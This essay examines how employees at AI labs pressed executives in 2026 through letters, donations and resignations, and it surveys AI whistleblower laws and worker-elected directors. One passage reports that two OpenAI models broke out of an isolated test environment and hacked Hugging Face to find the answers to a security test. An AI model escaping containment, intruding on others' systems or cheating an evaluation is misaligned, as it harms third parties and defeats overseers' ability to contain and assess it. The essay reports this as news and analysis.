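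Employees also give up less by leaving when the labs resemble one another. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) observes that many of the labs are building similar products with the same distant goal. Employees who move between them can keep working on the problem they care about, usually for more money. That makes a threat to leave more believable, but it also makes it tempting to leave without threatening to first.

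Staff departures could still weaken a founder's control by giving investors a reason to demand different terms. Investors can renegotiate control terms in each new funding round, and Garfinkle reports that they will ask for more conventional terms if a company's performance disappoints. A founder who keeps losing researchers may have to give up her extra votes to raise money. There is little sign of this so far. Axios suggested in October 2025 that investors should demand stricter terms to keep founders from leaving, but found in August 2026 that they had instead let founders sell more shares early.

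This kind of pressure would also serve the investors' aims, which may differ from those of the people who left. A researcher who resigns because a lab is taking too many risks could help bring in directors who want it to move faster.

*AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) reports that some researchers expect their bargaining power to shrink because AI may soon do more of the work of developing new models, which gives them a reason to take the best offer now. Weng's new job at OpenAI is in recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop better AI. If this work succeeds, labs will need fewer people like her, and founders will have less to fear from staff letters and resignations.

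## Staff pressure on AI company executives in 2026

In 2026, many researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed in their jobs and made demands, usually for more caution. They had some reason to expect results, because executives at OpenAI and Google had given in to staff before. By contrast, most of the researchers who left Thinking Machines and xAI made no demands first.

### Two earlier retreats

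In 2017 OpenAI was a small charity with no equity to give its programmers, who had taken large pay cuts to work there. Page Hedley, a policy and ethics adviser who later co-wrote *Not for Private Gain*, had presented ways to avoid an international arms race over AI. According to an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, Brockman proposed nearly the opposite. He suggested that OpenAI could raise money by making rival governments, including China's and Russia's, compete to pay for its technology.

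Executives discussed this "countries plan" with at least one potential donor. The executives dropped it later that month after several employees talked about quitting. In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz quotes Hedley's explanation that the prospect of losing staff "had more weight in Sam's calculations" than the danger of war between great powers.

OpenAI called the story "ridiculous" and said people had only discussed ways to encourage cooperation between nations, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*. Farrow and Marantz's account is more convincing because they relied on documents from the time and several participants. Aschenbrenner told a similar story in 2024, but Al-Sibai's *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* noted that he had only heard it from colleagues.

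It is less certain that anyone threatened to quit. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, wrote that employees had, but Farrow and Marantz wrote only that they had talked about quitting. Altman may just have heard that people were unhappy and guessed what they would do. A few resignations would have been a serious loss for such a small laboratory.

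Google's staff used a more public method in 2018. The company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen people resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The contract was tiny compared with Google's revenue, so the concession cost the company little. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

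### The campaign against Brockman's political giving

In 2026, OpenAI's staff again opposed Brockman, this time over political donations from his own money. He and his wife, Anna, had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a network that campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation. It was built around a super PAC, an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Gizmodo reported that, according to election records, the couple each gave the network $12.5 million in 2025, for a total of $25 million, half of their pledge. They gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. Mission Local's report that they had given $50 million combined the donations to both groups, and the total matches the original pledge only by coincidence.

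The network's main target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that imposes safety and reporting duties on the largest AI developers. Many OpenAI researchers thought such laws were needed and disliked seeing their company president's money spent against him.

In May 2026, employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the company's links to Leading the Future. One of them told Transformer that the meeting was tense (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) traces the dispute through internal Slack messages. On 1 June, Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed a public statement on the subject for staff. In the statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that it had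 never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

Some employees welcomed the statement, including Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, who added that he disliked much of what he had heard about the group. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, said staff could now show the statement to congressional aides.

But the company had not mentioned that Lehane advised on creating the network, which Transformer pointed out. Nathan Leamer, who ran an affiliated lobbying group called Build American AI, had also told the outlet in May that OpenAI was one of "four separate entities" funding his project. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had paid for any of it. Leamer may have been loosely counting Brockman's money as OpenAI's. Even so, employees reassured by the statement were relying on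 executives to describe their own actions, much as the signatories of the November 2023 letter had relied on Murati.

*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that by July seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up partly to oppose Brockman's side. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of this, and three named colleagues gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe also gave $200,000 to a group supporting Bores and $28,000 directly to candidates. He said that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that held companies accountable.

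The OpenAI safety researchers' gifts to Guardrails Alliance had no realistic chance of winning elections on their own. The group had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, against nearly $76 million for Leading the Future's main super PAC. Bores narrowly lost his primary even though larger safety groups spent more than $19 million supporting him. The gifts did more to embarrass Brockman, OpenAI's president, because reporters could now write that the company's own safety researchers were paying to oppose him.

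Anthropic employees gave more, but Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that they donated in line with their CEO, Dario Amodei. He gave $1 million to Public First, a pro-regulation super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and staff at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million.

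At the end of September, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to pay the second $25 million. He called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

Staff pressure very probably contributed to Brockman's decision. He announced it to employees, and a distraction is a problem mainly for the people trying to get work done. But *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) attributed the retreat to an intense backlash that went well beyond the company. The retreat was also limited, since the election was five weeks away, Leading the Future had already received the first $25 million, and having no plans to give does not rule out giving later.

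No employee is known to have threatened to resign over the gifts, but the possibility may have been enough to put pressure on executives. In November 2023, investors had wanted Altman back partly to stop the staff from leaving. By 2026, at least one OpenAI investor saw caution as a way to retain staff, telling Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

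### What changed OpenAI's position on state laws

Researchers also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting it in several states. A company spokesperson acknowledged "a lot of debate" inside OpenAI but said "what ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology". The timing fits this explanation for some of the changes but not others.

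In April 2026 OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability if they met light transparency requirements. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was a weak response to catastrophic risk and unlikely to pass. OpenAI's employees were also disappointed. Within about a month the company had disavowed the liability shield and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill that required outside audits of large developers.

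OpenAI did not say at the time that new capabilities had changed its mind. For *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Transformer obtained written testimony in which Caitlin Niedermeyer, who represented the company, told Illinois senators that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said that OpenAI had been silent on the provision and that some people had mistaken this for approval. This is a weak excuse, because OpenAI had testified in favour of the bill and the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". It also differs from the explanation the spokesperson gave in October, since OpenAI could not have given up the liability shield because of new capabilities if it had never wanted it.

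The technology better explains what happened in September. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a security test OpenAI was giving them. OpenAI paused parts of its development of new models, then released GPT-6 Astra, a large advance, in early September. Pachocki, who had quit on the night of Altman's removal and was by then chief scientist, wrote in an essay quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

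On 9 September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announced that OpenAI would support four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. He admitted that the company had not endorsed some of them before, and said it had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". The legislature had already passed all four. The endorsement could still help persuade the governor to sign them, but OpenAI could no longer get them weakened, so it gave up less by supporting them then than it would have in the spring.

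Neither explanation accounts for what Leading the Future did. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after OpenAI had endorsed it and the bill had passed. Leading the Future itself endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions of dollars against Bores. Neither group had AI researchers to keep happy or models of its own to worry about. They may have been following OpenAI, as Transformer suggested, but they may also have noticed that voters and legislators wanted rules. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had also adapted to public opinion and started trying to shape laws they no longer expected to stop.

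Staff pressure and the technology itself also partly overlap as explanations, because executives learn what a new model can do largely from the researchers who built and tested it, and those researchers judge how alarming the results are. When Pachocki calls for extreme caution, he is both an employee putting pressure on the company and its best source on the technology. Most likely, staff complaints hastened the reversal in Illinois, while the summer's accidents and new models made the September position possible. The public mood made both the reversal and the September position easier to adopt.

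A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a policy leader, because the company would oppose a proposal and later support it. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner. The complaint has some force even for people who like the researchers' politics. Lawmakers negotiating with a company need to know that its position will last, and the few dozen scientists who can change it are unelected.

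### The letters about the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) prompted a different kind of letter in February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Meanwhile, the department was negotiating with Google and OpenAI.

Employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". More than 330 had signed by 27 February, according to *AI For Us, Not Against Us* (2026), a public petition supporting them. They asked the two companies' leaders to put aside their rivalry and refuse the same two uses, but did not threaten to leave.

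The signatories were trying to solve a problem between companies similar to the one Granovetter described between individuals. If Google expects OpenAI to accept the military's terms, Google would lose a customer by refusing and prevent nothing, and OpenAI is in the same position if it expects Google to accept. Employees hoped to reduce what both companies would lose by refusing, by showing executives at each that the other's staff would resist. This could work only if executives believed that their rival's staff had real influence, and a letter from a few hundred people at companies of that size was weak evidence of it.

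OpenAI nevertheless signed a deal with the department soon afterwards, as PC Gamer noted. The letter therefore did not lead to a joint refusal to do business with the department, though staff may have made OpenAI's negotiators more careful about the terms. At Anthropic, where the founders and most of the researchers already agreed about the two uses, staff opinion discouraged compromise. Curi reported that its researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a settlement with the Pentagon.

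In spring 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 London staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of Google's military contracts. A union can't promise to take everyone to a rival, but unlike an open letter, it can keep the same people organised from one dispute to the next.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest staff statement of 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, shortly after the Hugging Face breach became public. It warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing the whole industry if that became necessary. It did not ask any company to slow down yet, and nobody threatened to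 resign.

The number of signatures rose over the following days. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, when it had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported 1,224 the next day, and the software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. Mowshowitz also reproduced an early breakdown by company, which used employee counts from LinkedIn.

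| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are small, but an unusual number of the signatories were senior. They included Pachocki and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, at OpenAI; Amodei and several of his co-founders at Anthropic; the chief scientists of Meta and Thinking Machines; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

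The petition is a poor example of staff restraining executives, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Altman said the same week that he had discussed a "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Executives and employees were asking a third party to do something that neither wanted to attempt alone. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that a company that slows down by itself may only lose ground to less careful rivals, so the labs wanted rules that would bind all of them at once and a neutral body to check compliance.

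A sceptic could say that the petition let executives look cautious without changing what they did. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that the petition was "softpedaling" and hid the danger behind vague phrases such as "emerging risks". Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and correct, because it let people who disagreed about how great the danger was all sign. He is probably right that a blunter text would have lost many of the senior names. But it would also have been a clearer commitment, which would have made it harder for executives who signed to carry on exactly as before.

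The anonymous signatures, almost a quarter of the first day's list, suggest that some staff still thought signing was risky even when their own chief executive had signed. Some may only have wanted to avoid journalists or online harassment. With the November 2023 letter, by contrast, the people who did not sign had the most to worry about at work.

### The October dismissals

On 1 October, the day after the New York Times reported that Brockman was withholding his donation, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated its policies "on accessing and handling sensitive company information" and had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. They had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report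 that at least some of the material concerned the design of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

A company that fears hackers, and has just seen its own models break into another firm's systems, has good reason to guard details of how its infrastructure works. Those details might make it easier to attack, even if the researchers meant well.

The objections concerned which three people were fired and when. Korbak said he had been OpenAI's technical contact when METR, an independent group that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face hack. Critics had already complained that OpenAI gave METR only six days and too little access. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as though the company was "firing whistleblowers" and demanded an explanation. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, withheld judgement on the dismissals but doubted that whistleblower law protected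 disclosures to a private organisation.

Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that by 9 October the three researchers had published a letter answering the allegations, and OpenAI had responded with a memo to staff and a public statement. Outsiders cannot easily judge between the two sides, because the evidence that would show whether the researchers exposed a security secret or a safety failing is what OpenAI says they should not have shared.

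The dismissals do not prove that OpenAI was punishing dissent. Wolfe and Cerón Uribe had opposed its president publicly and by name, and there is no report that the company disciplined either of them. Sneha Revanur, head of the advocacy group Encode, had told Fearn that the political donations suggested employees felt free to oppose their leaders. OpenAI seems to have tolerated employees sharing opinions with outsiders and giving them money, but not giving them information.

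The line between criticizing a company and disclosing its confidential information still limits what staff pressure can achieve. A researcher may say publicly that the company is moving too fast, but managers can answer that the public doesn't know what safeguards exist. If she discloses the details that would settle the point, she may lose her job and unvested shares. Other employees would have noticed that people working on the company's most embarrassing accident lost theirs, whatever the real reason.

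David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) in Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. Robinson's criticism carries weight because he was responsible for explaining the company's safety work to the public. By leaving, he went further than most of the year's petitioners, but like the founders who left xAI and Thinking Machines, he could no longer offer to stay if the company changed.

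### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to invent modern AI, published an essay addressed to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Coxon's resignation from Anthropic a month earlier had already drawn wide attention to the question of whether they should leave.

There are good reasons to follow the advice to leave. A safety researcher's work makes a company's models easier to sell, and her presence reassures customers and regulators. She may also change her mind to suit her employer, particularly if most of her savings are in its shares. After leaving, she can advise governments or work for an outside evaluator, and she can speak without permission about anything she has not promised to keep secret.

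The reply follows from Hirschman's observation that an organisation can lose the people most willing to argue when its members leave. OpenAI's employees could press Lehane in May because only people at the company could attend the meeting. Brockman also had little reason to give former staff an explanation of his donations.

At a hypothetical laboratory, 40 of the 200 senior researchers object to a risky plan, and managers will cancel it if at least 30 object. If all 40 stay, the managers cancel the plan. If 15 take Bengio's advice and leave, the remaining 25 are too few to stop it. But if all 40 leave together, the laboratory loses a fifth of its senior researchers and may be unable to carry out the plan for some time. The advice therefore works best when many people follow it at once, and it may do harm when only a few do.

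The example assumes that managers listen to employees who stay, which is the main point in dispute. OpenAI's record gives some support to both sides. By Kokotajlo's count, its staff working on the long-term safety of AGI fell by almost half in 2024, yet two years later enough critics remained to trouble its president. They won concessions on political donations and state laws. Nobody has shown that they made OpenAI delay a product, which many of the people who left had wanted it to do.

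For most researchers, whether to leave probably depends on the job. Someone who can stop a dangerous release, or would at least hear of it beforehand, gives up a lot by leaving. The loss is much smaller for a researcher whose safety work never affects a decision, and the company may value her mainly for appearances.

### How this differed from November 2023

| | Staff involved | What they wanted | Threat to leave | Result |
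|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 letter | 747 of 770 | Altman back and the directors out | Yes, loosely worded | Mostly granted |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" | More than 330 at two companies | Refusal of two military uses | None | OpenAI signed a deal |
| Brockman's donations | Seven known donors to one opposing group, and others who complained internally | Distance from Leading the Future | None known | Second $25 million withheld |
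| "Pacing the Frontier" | More than 1,300 across the industry | Government help to prepare for a slowdown | None | Two companies endorsed it |

OpenAI's staff needed near unanimity in 2023 because they were asking directors to give up their seats. The 2026 campaigns involved a few hundred people at any one company, and their demands were small enough that executives could meet them without losing their jobs. A minority could have influence because its members were hard to replace. Executives can hardly avoid noticing that 3% of their staff are unhappy when the 3% includes the chief scientist.

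Staff had also grown much richer. OpenAI's valuation had grown about tenfold since the Thrive sale, and a stock market listing was approaching. Several hundred employees still signed, which may suggest, but does not prove, that equity does not tie employees to their executives.

However, they were risking little of that money. A law requiring audits of every large developer hardly changes OpenAI's position against its rivals, and it may even suit a company that can afford the auditors. Brockman donated his own money, and "Pacing the Frontier" would have slowed all developers together or none of them. In November 2023, by contrast, an employee who refused to sign the staff letter was siding with directors whose decision threatened her savings. No group of AI researchers in 2026 is known to have asked for something that would clearly have cut the value of its own shares, such as a long delay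 to a profitable model while competitors released theirs.

Staff, who did not need to defend a share price, did a job that a board might have done. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, which campaigns for disclosure of corporate political spending, told Fearn that directors should consider how an executive's personal donations might damage the company. OpenAI's directors may have raised the matter with Brockman privately. The public pressure came from researchers, who had no authority over him and had to make the argument unpleasant enough that he preferred to end it.

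## Legal protections and formal votes for staff

OpenAI's researchers could embarrass Brockman over his donations but had no formal say over them. Staff can inform or restrain a board less destructively if the law protects them when they report a danger, or if they elect some of its directors. Several American states now offer some of that protection, and German workers have elected directors for decades.

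### The "right to warn" letter

OpenAI's exit agreements set off the campaign for legal protection. On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not use agreements to stop people criticising it over risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
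2. Current and former staff can raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, through a process whose anonymity they can verify.
3. The company will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect its trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

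The wording about money went further than OpenAI's promise in May, because a company can hinder a vested benefit without cancelling it, for example by leaving a critic out of a tender offer.

Thirteen people signed the letter, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo signed openly. He had earlier risked nearly $2 million in vested equity to keep his right to speak, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried AI researchers were not yet illegal.

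OpenAI told reporters that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and already had an anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment. Neither company publicly adopted the four principles, though OpenAI relaxed its rules on share sales that month and in October published its internal policy on raising concerns. Anthropic said in July that it was dropping its non-disparagement clauses. The letter probably had more effect on legislators. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, says the uproar over OpenAI's exit documents helped persuade lawmakers that AI staff needed their own law.

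### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first such law to take effect, in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strongest protection is for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone.

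It is unclear how many people that includes. The institute's analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, suggests that a court could limit the term to part of the safety team or extend it to anyone who works on information security. Contractors are not covered, because legislators removed them from the bill before passing it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. However, any employee may report a breach of the law under California's general labour code.

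Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate. These recipients do not include journalists or private safety groups. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had allegedly given confidential material to a private safety group, so SB 53 would not clearly have protected them.

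The provision most useful to a board applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, give whoever made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company need not show it to that person, so an anonymous complaint about a chief executive could reach the other directors without the chief executive seeing it. In 2023, Sutskever had to use a disappearing email to send other directors his complaint about Altman without Altman finding out.

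The law covers employees' complaints only if they concern a catastrophic risk or a breach of the state's AI safety rules. Most of the OpenAI directors' objections to Altman were about his candour with them, and the law gives employees no channel for reporting that.

SB 53 forbids retaliation but does not define it or mention employees' equity in that context. (A clause providing that "loss of value of equity" is not property damage keeps a fall in the share price from counting towards the $1 billion damage threshold, and does not concern staff pay.) A company that cancelled a whistleblower's vested shares would probably lose in court. One that left her out of the next share sale could more easily give an innocent reason, but once she showed that her report contributed to the decision, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

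SB 53 bars developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop covered employees from reporting these dangers to the authorities. OpenAI could not now use its old exit agreement to block such reports, but the law does not stop a company from paying employees not to talk to the press. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, so the employee's own lawsuit is the larger deterrent.

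### Other states and the bill in Congress

New York's original RAISE Act protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns, but the amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, omits these protections, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). AI staff in New York still have some protection under section 740 of the state's labour law, which applies to all industries and is in some ways better than SB 53. The text published by FindLaw covers former employees and contractors, sets no minimum number of deaths that a danger must threaten, and protects people who refuse to take part in a dangerous activity. In most cases, though, staff must tell a supervisor before they go to a public body.

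Illinois's law also takes effect in January 2027. Its whistleblower rules include an anonymous channel, monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors and a state hotline. California already has all four, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) cites them as reasons Illinois's rules are stronger. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* also defines a covered employee in almost the same words as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the act as modelled largely on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so staff in Illinois will probably face the same doubt about equity.

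Connecticut's protections took effect on 1 October 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation*. They too concern reports of catastrophic risks. Large developers may not "discharge, discipline, or penalize" covered employees for protected reports, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, and must set up an internal reporting process by January 2027. Excluding an employee from a share sale could count as penalising them, but a court would have to decide.

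Senator Chuck Grassley and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The draft Great American AI Act contains a third version. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that this bill would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Staff might therefore gain federal protection but lose some state protections. When Sayidali and colleagues wrote in late August, Congress had enacted none of the three.

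| | California's SB 53 | New York's section 740 | Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the AI safety rules | Breaches of any law, and substantial and specific dangers to the public | Breaches of federal law, poor responses to substantial and specific dangers, and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
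| To whom | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | Supervisors and public bodies | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues who can act |
| Threats to equity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but damages include "other remuneration" | Not mentioned |

Grassley's bill would cover far more people and many more dangers than SB 53. Its main weakness is that it protects employees who report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, rather than the danger itself. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that an employer could point to even a cosmetic response and argue that the employee had no protection. They also want the law to cover public disclosure when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent, which is close to what the letter's signatories asked for in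 2024.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* bars employers from threatening or discriminating against whistleblowers in the terms of their employment or "post-employment". The inclusion of "post-employment" could help a former employee whom a company shuts out of a share sale. It is less clear what she would recover, because the bill provides double back pay and courts disagree about whether back pay includes unvested equity. Gitau and colleagues cite a recent California ruling that stock options are not wages.

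Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 a year in salary and another $700,000 in vesting shares. Her employer fires her for reporting a danger, and she wins her case two years later, having lost $2 million. If the court doubles only her lost salary, she receives $1.2 million, which is $800,000 less than she lost, but if it also doubles the shares, she receives $4 million. Gitau and colleagues would explicitly include equity in the definition of back pay. Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence expressly listing equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation. Both changes are sensible, but a clawback clause might not help someone who keeps all their shares and cannot sell them.

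Both groups also want Congress to copy a rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, that makes imposing a silencing agreement a violation even if nobody obeys it. Employees often don't know that such an agreement is unenforceable, so it can deter them from speaking out for years without being reviewed by a judge.

### Directors elected by the workforce

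Whistleblower laws help staff get information to people who can act on it, but they do not let staff take part in the decision. German law does, under a system called codetermination. A large German company has a management board, which runs it, and a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers. Nobody may sit on both. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, the workforce elects half of the supervisory board by secret ballot, but the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has a second vote in a tie. In companies with between 500 and 2,000 employees, which would have included OpenAI in 2023, the workforce elects a third of the supervisory board.

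Economists long worried that owners would invest less if workers on the board could claim part of the return. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested this in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021) using a German reform. In August 1994 Germany stopped requiring worker directors at newly incorporated stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but kept the requirement for existing ones. The economists compared companies incorporated shortly before the change with those incorporated shortly after. This was a better test than simply comparing companies with and without worker directors, which the law sorts by size. They also checked the result against limited liability companies of the same ages, which the reform did not affect.

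Companies with worker directors invested more, had more capital in total and per worker, and outsourced less. They did not pay higher wages for comparable workers, and their profitability was not clearly different. The economists suggest that a seat on the board lets workers bargain over investment, or gives them and the owners a regular way to talk.

In 2004, by contrast, Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found that German companies where workers held half the board seats traded at a 31% discount to those where workers held a third. Differences in company size complicate that comparison, so the 1994 study is more convincing. But its worker directors were always a minority and could not have blocked a decision alone, and the employees it covered lived on wages. The study gives some reason to think that a few directors elected by staff would not ruin an AI company, but no direct evidence about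 whether they would protect its mission.

One risk of putting employee representatives on a board is that they may help a popular chief executive defeat the chair of the board that supervises him, as happened at Volkswagen. In April 2015 Ferdinand Piëch, who chaired the supervisory board, publicly withdrew his support from the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. The employee representatives and other powerful directors backed Winterkorn, and Piëch resigned about two weeks later. In September American regulators announced that the company had cheated on diesel emissions tests, and Winterkorn resigned too. Piëch had not publicly accused Winterkorn of cheating, so the scandal doesn't prove that the employee representatives misjudged the evidence they had.

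OpenAI's staff would probably have elected directors who shared their support for Altman. If the company had added three staff directors to its board of six, the four directors who dismissed him would have needed a fifth vote, and Altman, Brockman and the staff directors could have blocked them. The German ban on managers serving on supervisory boards would have excluded Altman and Brockman. On a board of four outsiders and two staff directors, the outsiders could still have dismissed Altman by four votes to two.

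In 2023, however, the directors had enough votes and still lost, so staff directors would have been more useful before the vote. They could have read Sutskever's memo, asked the colleagues it mentioned whether it was right, and warned the outside directors that the staff would revolt. If the evidence had persuaded them, they could have told the staff so on the Friday afternoon, and people would have had more reason to believe two elected colleagues than three outsiders they hardly knew.

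Staff directors would have made secrecy harder to keep because, even if bound to confidentiality, they would have worked with Altman every day. They would also have owned PPUs a month before a sale, so OpenAI's conflict-of-interest rule would have required them to give up their units or sit out some of the most important decisions. They would most likely have opposed an immediate dismissal and pressed for a warning or an investigation. That would have been better if Altman's faults were correctable, but dangerous if he had used the time to replace Toner.

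### Ballots, reasons and the right to sell

Some narrower changes would not require a new kind of board. One is to replace public signatures with a secret ballot. British unions have had to hold one before a strike since 1984. An AI company's bylaws could, for example, require an outside firm to poll all staff three days after a tenth of them object to a board decision. The poll would ask separately whether the directors should resign, whether the chief executive should return, whether an independent investigator should examine the evidence, and whether the voter would really leave.

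A secret ballot would deal with the pressure to sign that some OpenAI employees described in 2023, and would let people such as Aschenbrenner, who wanted the directors to go but disliked the letter, give an accurate answer. It would not make the staff less powerful. If 500 of 770 people voted in secret that they would leave, the directors would face much the same danger as before, with less reason to hope that the staff were bluffing. A ballot also does nothing about a share sale that depends on one person, and people can vote only on what they know.

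A duty to give reasons would help with that last problem. German companies may dismiss a member of the management board before their term ends only for good cause, such as a serious breach of duty or a shareholders' vote of no confidence. American rules are weaker, requiring a listed company to announce its chief executive's departure within four business days but not to explain it. A rule for mission boards could, for example, require directors to give their specific reasons and evidence within two days to a small committee already elected by staff. The committee would keep the details confidential and tell colleagues whether the evidence supported the charges.

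OpenAI's staff would then have had a better way to judge the evidence than relying on Murati's signature. But the directors would have had to show the committee where the screenshots came from, and some witnesses will not speak if they expect to be identified. Giving reasons would also do little to sway an employee who accepts that the chief executive misled the board but still wants him back to protect the share price.

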